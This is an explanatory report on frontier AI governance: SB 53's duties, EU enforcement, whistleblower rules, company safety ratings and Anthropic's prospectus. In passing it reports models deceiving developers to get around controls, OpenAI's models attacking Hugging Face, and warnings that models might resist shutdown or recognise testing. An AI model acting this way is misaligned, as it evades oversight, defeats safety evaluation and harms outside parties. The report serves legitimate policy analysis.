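California's SB 53 leaves companies freer to choose their own structure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents to that office. Some of these duties, including the framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

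The framework must describe the internal governance practices that will make sure the company follows its own procedures. The law does not require a chief risk officer, a board committee or an internal audit team, so a company can comply with a structure that would fall short of the EU code's examples, as long as it describes that structure and sticks to it.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A promise to test models for hacking ability "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to test every model before release. The law may therefore encourage companies to write vague frameworks, although doing so could damage their reputations.

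A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

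Applying that definition requires someone at the company to make a difficult judgment. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without causing any known injuries. Lawyers deciding whether SB 53 required a report would therefore have had to judge whether the models had deceived OpenAI and how much the attack revealed about catastrophic risk.

The public will not see most of these reports. California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports, assessments of risks from internal use and covered whistleblower reports from the state's public records law. The exemption lets companies share sensitive details with officials, but outsiders must trust the state to notice a bad report. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies.

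SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk even if the company has not broken the law. OpenAI's head of preparedness would almost certainly qualify, but someone hired to lobby state governments probably would not, even after hearing about the same danger in a meeting.

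Large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns internally and anonymously. The developer must update the person who raised a concern every month and tell officers and directors about reports at least every quarter. Safety staff can therefore bring a concern to the company's leaders even if their manager wants them to keep quiet.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's general whistleblower law covers only employees, although AI companies often use contractors to attack and test their models. SB 53 does not protect contractors either.

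### Which rules apply now, and who signed the code

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The EU's duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). From that date, it could demand information, gain access to a model or order a company to withdraw one.

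The EU can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $24 billion, the limit would be $720 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation.

By August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral had signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on responsibility, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the AI Act but must show its compliance another way.

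Signing a safety commitment reveals little about how a company is run. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. The index ranked Mistral last of nine companies and found that it had no published safety framework. The index's reviewers gave companies without a framework a little credit for signing safety commitments, but one reviewer dismissed such commitments as generic.

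Illinois has gone further than California by passing SB 315, which requires independent audits and so makes some kind of third line compulsory. The index's reviewers welcomed the requirement but warned that it would matter only if the state enforced it strictly.

### What experts wanted in 2023

Experts supported dedicated risk officers before these laws existed. In spring 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues, most of them at the research organization GovAI, sent a survey to 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The respondents rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build highly capable AI should do, including that each should have a chief risk officer.

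On average, the respondents agreed with all 50 statements, including that companies should have a chief risk officer. They were more united on testing, with 98% agreeing that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit their models.

The survey records what a selected group thought before any company had published a safety framework. Forty-one of the people invited did not reply, and those who cared most about safety may have been more likely to answer. Respondents could also easily agree with 50 good ideas because they didn't have to choose between them. A company with money for only one new team would learn little from the survey about whether to hire a risk officer or more testers.

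### How the ratings compare companies

Many of the practices from that survey also appear in the ratings by SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on practices in aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

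Risk governance covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. Anthropic led again with 49%, followed by the Abu Dhabi company G42 with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. The median was 20%. A company that copied the best practice on every point would have scored 75%, so most could have improved substantially by adopting practices already in use.

Anthropic and OpenAI earned their points in different ways:

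| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% |
| Committee that advises management on risk | 10% | 90% |
| Board committee that oversees risk | 25% | 90% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% |
| Outside audit | 75% | 50% |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 90% | 25% |

SaferAI gave OpenAI a zero for an executive risk officer because it grades what a framework commits a company to do, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not mention a head of preparedness. Hiring Dylan Scandinaro for that post two months later would not have changed the score. This way of grading is sensible because OpenAI could leave the post empty without breaking any promise in the framework, and had just done so for most of a year.

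The method also has weaknesses, because a company can publish a good procedure and ignore it, or follow one it never publishes. Anthropic got 75% for outside audits even though its auditors would check only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures made its models safer. The scores also predate the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy and the safety committee on Anthropic's board. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

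The Future of Life Institute relies more on expert judgment. For its July index, staff gathered evidence up to June 3, and a panel of seven outside experts graded each company from A to F. Risk governance is one of four indicators behind the grade for safety frameworks. The grade for "governance and accountability" covers a company's legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers.

| Company | SaferAI, risk governance | Index, safety frameworks | Index, governance and accountability |
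|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | C | C- |
| Meta | 15% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Both ratings rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second among these five companies. They rank the other three differently, partly because they measure different things. SaferAI gave xAI points for promises such as protecting whistleblowers, but the index's reviewers found no defined decision-making authority that could make xAI's risk thresholds binding.

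The reviewers' advice is often more useful than the grades. They urged Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and establish an independent audit, because they could not tell which internal body could stop a model without executives' agreement. They told OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Hiring someone famous would not solve either problem if the company's rules stayed the same.

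### Do prominent hires go with better scores?

Anthropic and OpenAI have made most of the prominent hires described so far, and they also lead the index. But the number of hires does not match the scores very well. OpenAI had 22 former senior Biden officials, Anthropic 14 and Meta nine, yet Anthropic scored better than OpenAI on every measure in the table, and G42 also scored higher than OpenAI on risk governance. With only three companies, the rankings by hires and by score would match perfectly by chance one time in six.

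Changes in the grades over time also give little sign that hiring improves a company's rating. OpenAI filled its vacant preparedness post between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, and the July edition that followed, but its governance grade fell from C+ to C, while Anthropic's rose from B- to B. The panel gained a new member between the two editions, so such small changes may reflect the graders as much as the companies. The July edition came too early to cover the attack on Hugging Face or Paul Christiano's arrival on the SSC.

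Neither rating tests whether hires improve scores. Hiring and scores could easily rise together at a wealthy company, because it can afford both well-known recruits and the lawyers and researchers who write a detailed framework. A new hire could still raise a later score by persuading the company to change its rules.

### What Anthropic told investors

A share-sale prospectus can also help identify who is responsible for risk, because a company can be sued if it misleads investors. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus assigns board oversight of safety to the safety and risk committee, which includes Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Daniela Amodei chairs the full board, according to Financial Express, and Reed Hastings is the lead independent director, according to The Standard.

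The committee fits the EU code's example for oversight, and neither member works for Anthropic. But published accounts of the prospectus do not mention a power to halt releases, which OpenAI's SSC has, or name an executive responsible for safety risk. The Responsible Scaling Policy therefore remains the clearer guide to who makes decisions inside the company.

Anthropic's prospectus discloses more about the dangers. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 80 of the draft's 261 main pages cover risk factors, while 48 describe the business. Anthropic warned that its models might resist being shut down. It also said that models may recognize when the company is testing them, which limits how well it can judge their safety.

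Lawyers have good reason to include every risk they can think of, so the length of the list shows little about how Anthropic manages those risks. The blogger thezvi thought the October version played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic also told investors its public mission might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. That disclosure is more useful to anyone judging the directors. If the safety committee ever recommends such a delay, shareholders will find it harder to complain that nobody warned them.

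The draft gave no figure for safety spending. Anthropic had separately said that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July. If the company published that share regularly, outsiders could see whether its risk officers were getting more resources as its models became more dangerous.
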